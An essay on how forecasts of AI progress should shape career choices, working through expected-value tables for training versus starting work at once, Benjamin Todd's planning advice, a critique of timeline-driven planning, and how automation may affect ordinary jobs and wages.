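The people whose predictions for 2025 Epoch AI reviewed were close on most tests, but they underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. They guessed 62%, and the best AI scored 82%. The AI 2027 team overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI was improving at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

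Todd's list of misses is less damning than it looks because the misses aren't independent. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and he says his own forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who did the same would have been too low on nearly every question, so the record is closer to one big surprise than to a dozen. It is a good reason to put more weight on early dates than the median expert did in the spring, but it doesn't show that the earliest forecasts are right.

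Forecasts about the economy should be judged separately from forecasts about AI capabilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that the people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that AI completes far shorter tasks inside OpenAI and Google than benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. Rising test scores are therefore a poor reason to expect job losses to come correspondingly sooner.

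### Starting now or training first

Suppose a graduate wants to reduce the risks of AI. If she takes a job now, she contributes 1 unit of value a year. If she trains for three years first, she contributes nothing during the training and 2 units a year afterwards. At some point she can no longer make a difference, perhaps because governments and companies have already made the important decisions.

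| Her chance to matter ends after | Starting now | Training first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 0 |
| 6 years | 6 | 6 |
| 15 years | 15 | 24 |

Starting now is better by 2 units in the short case, worse by 9 in the long case, and equal in the six-year case. It is therefore the better choice on average only if the short case is more than 4.5 times as likely as the long one.

If she gives the three cases probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, starting now is worth 0.4 × 2 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.25 × 15 = 6.65 units, and training is worth 8.1. If the probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, starting now is worth 4.1 units and training is worth 3.6. Most people would call even the first set a short timeline, because it gives her a 75% chance of having six years or less, but with those probabilities she should still train.

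She would have missed this if she had planned around her median. With the first set of odds, her median is six years, and the two plans tie at that point, but training is about a fifth better once she counts all three cases. This is why Ord recommends planning with the whole distribution. He used to think there was no time to write another book about the risks to humanity. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, but he thinks there is only a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will come within five years, so the project keeps 80% of its expected value.

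Someone making a career decision should probably use wider ranges in their forecasts than first seem right to them. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, their ranges were so narrow and conflicting that at most half could be right.

### What matters more than the date

The result depends heavily on the assumption that training doubles her output. At 40/35/25, training is worthwhile if it multiplies her yearly output by more than about 1.6, and at 70/20/10 by more than about 2.3. Someone whose output would rise by 40% should start now under either set of odds, and someone whose output would triple should train under either. Only people in between need to know which odds are right. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, a forum post from 2023, makes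 the same point without numbers, arguing that how well a particular PhD suits someone can easily matter more than matching a path to the median date.

The length of the training matters too. If one year were enough to double her output, she would produce 2, 10 and 28 units in the three cases, so training would be no worse even in the shortest case.

One person's work may also count for more if time is short, because fewer people will have joined the field. With the 40/35/25 split, work in the short case would have to count about 2.8 times as much for starting now to be the better choice. Trevor Levin uses a multiplier of three in a 2026 post for the newsletter Multiplier. He imagines someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy that would make her 40% more effective every year until 2036.

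- With a median date of the end of 2033, the choice is a tie: seven years of work without the degree, or five years at 1.4 with it.
- He then spreads the important decisions about AI over time, with 15% of them before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and the rest later. Starting now covers 60% of them and the degree is worth 1.4 × 45% = 63%, so the degree wins.
- Finally he triples the weight of anything before 2029. Starting now wins by 90 to 63.

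Any multiplier above 1.2 would have reversed the second result. Levin took his multiplier from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey, and says it may be totally wrong.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that such a multiplier doesn't apply to everyone. The researchers estimate that a future without an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable if AI automates its own development by 2035 and not by 2027, because institutions would have had longer to prepare. Concentrating on the early case then makes sense only for people who could reduce the risk of a takeover by 30–50% more in that case. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably meet this condition and donors probably don't. A student who needs three more years of training doesn't look much like the first group. The researchers call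 their estimates rough.

Training may also have benefits, such as higher pay, that last after she can no longer make a difference. At 70/20/10, starting now comes out half a unit ahead, so training's other benefits only need to be worth six months of her present work to close the gap.

She can change her mind as well. The table adds two flexible plans to the original pair.

| Plan | 2 years | 6 years | 15 years | Value at 40/35/25 | Value at 70/20/10 |
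|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now and carry on | 2 | 6 | 15 | 6.65 | 4.1 |
| Train first and finish | 0 | 6 | 24 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Train first, but leave for a job after a year if time is short | 1 | 6 | 24 | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| Work for two years, then train if there is still time | 2 | 4 | 22 | 7.7 | 4.4 |

At odds of 70/20/10, being able to leave the course early adds 0.7 units to training, more than the half unit between the two original plans, but she would need a year's warning. Working for two years and then training is the best of the four plans at those odds, and it needs no warning because she only has to notice that her work still matters. A course that lets students defer entry or leave with a lesser qualification may therefore be worth more to her than a better forecast.

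### Todd's advice on planning for several timelines

In his May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by about 2030 to a plateau lasting decades. In the middle one, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay automated AI research until the early 2030s.

Some people argue for acting as if the earliest scenario were certain, because the world would then be least prepared and each person's help would count most. Todd agrees that early work is more valuable, but notes that most people also become more useful with time, perhaps 10 or 100 times more after a decade in government. He concludes that the best year to aim for is usually a little later than the shortest scenario suggests, and later for students than for people already established.

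He also bases a person's planning horizon on when she will have the best opportunities, rather than on the date of AGI. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* that some of these opportunities may come after AGI, even 10 or 15 years after if the change is gradual. He thinks everyone should plan over at least five to ten years.

One of his examples slightly overstates the case for retraining. He said that a year of training that raises someone's productivity by 20% makes up for the lost time in roughly four or five years, so it is worthwhile even with a five-year horizon. If she does no useful work during that year, she needs five more years to make up for it. Over a five-year horizon, she would do 4 × 1.2 = 4.8 years' worth of work at her old rate, instead of 5. But he adds that retraining often raises people's impact by much more than 20%, and at 40% she would do 5.6 years'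 worth.

In SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (July 2026), Todd recommends ABZ planning for people who can't tell which scenario they are in. Plan A is the option a person would most like to try, plan B is a set of nearby alternatives, and plan Z is a safe fallback.

Todd gave this advice before the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027. After that change, Mowshowitz wrote that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it relies on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback. Taken literally, his first rule would forbid every three-year course. That seems too strict for an individual, since he himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. The rule makes more sense for governments and AI companies, which can't rely on others to prepare for 2027.

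### The case against planning by timelines

In April 2025, the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, argued in *Enough about AI timelines* that most new forecasts shouldn't change anyone's plans, because a plan that has to change with every forecast was too fragile to begin with. The writer had seen people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. These people treated the median date as a deadline, forgetting that a project can do good before it is finished and that by their own forecast they had an even chance of having more time.

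Forecasters' revisions support this argument. Anyone who changed their career plans each time the AI Futures Project revised its dates would have slowed down in late 2025 and hurried again in 2026.

One commenter agreed that people rely too much on a median year, but thought a narrower range of dates would still be extremely useful. The commenter also said forecasts had drawn the attention of governments that would otherwise have focused on other things. The PauseAI leader replied that forecasts frighten people and invite them to quibble about dates.

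The objection holds for small revisions. If the graduate moves from 40/35/25 to 45/33/22, the output she needs after training rises only from 1.64 to 1.70 times her present level. But 1.25 times would have been enough if she had been certain of having 15 years, and at 70/20/10 she needs 2.28 times. So it makes sense to rethink a long course after learning that AGI might be five years away instead of several decades, and then to ignore most of the monthly updates. A campaign for a pause also depends on timelines more than its leader suggests, because it achieves nothing if it succeeds too late.

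### Choosing an ordinary occupation

Someone who wants to be an accountant or a designer needs to know how much of the job AI will do, how soon employers will let it, and what she would lose if switching careers turned out to be a mistake. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is of limited use to her, because she isn't trying to influence AI before then.

Todd told 80,000 Hours that technologists are often too quick to assume that automation destroys jobs. When AI does part of a job, employers may want more workers, as Mousa argued in the case of radiologists. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers each bank branch needed, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for another 20 years. It fell only after customers began banking on their phones. Hinton now says his radiology prediction was wrong because he did not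 foresee the extra demand for scans and had too narrow an idea of what radiologists do, according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026).

Todd looks for skills that are hard to automate fully, that become more useful alongside AI, and that produce things people would buy much more of if they were cheaper. Accountancy is riskier than software by the last test, because most people need their accounts done only once a year. He also prefers skills that take other people a long time to learn. Waiting tables at an expensive restaurant may be hard to automate, but displaced workers can easily move into it, which limits how fast pay can rise. Electricians working on data centres in Virginia have already had large pay rises because few people can quickly replace them.

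The second question is how soon employers will adopt AI. The lack of large job losses so far is only mildly reassuring. Todd gives the example of an AI that does 0.5% of a job and improves eightfold each year. It does 4% in the second year, 32% in the third and nearly everything in the fourth. Eightfold is his upper estimate for yearly growth in the length of tasks AI can do, and the share of a job it can take over may well grow more slowly. Still, hardly anyone would notice such an AI in the employment figures until its second or third year. Todd thinks unemployment of around 10% could be quite likely, partly because the change may come so fast.

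Even someone who knew when AGI would arrive couldn't tell from the date alone whether wages would rise or fall. Todd described an Epoch AI model in which wages rise tenfold as AI takes over more tasks, then begin to crash several years after AI can do all of them. If 1% of tasks stay with humans, wages in the same model keep rising indefinitely. He said he didn't know which was more likely.

The cost of a wrong switch is easier to estimate. An office worker who earns $90,000 and could earn $60,000 in a safer trade loses $30,000 for every year she leaves too early. If leaving too late would mean an extra year out of work while she competed with other people who were retraining, she would lose $60,000, so she should leave now only if she expects her job to disappear within two years. With three extra years out of work, she should leave now if she expects it to disappear within six. These numbers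 are invented, but a worker can replace them with her own, and the time it takes to enter the other trade affects the answer as much as any forecast does.

A first-year student who changes degree gives up no salary and may lose only a few months of credits, so she can reasonably act on much weaker evidence than someone who would have to leave a paid job. She can also take a smaller step, such as adding a course in management or learning to check an AI's work in her own subject, and decide whether to change degree once she has seen what employers are doing.
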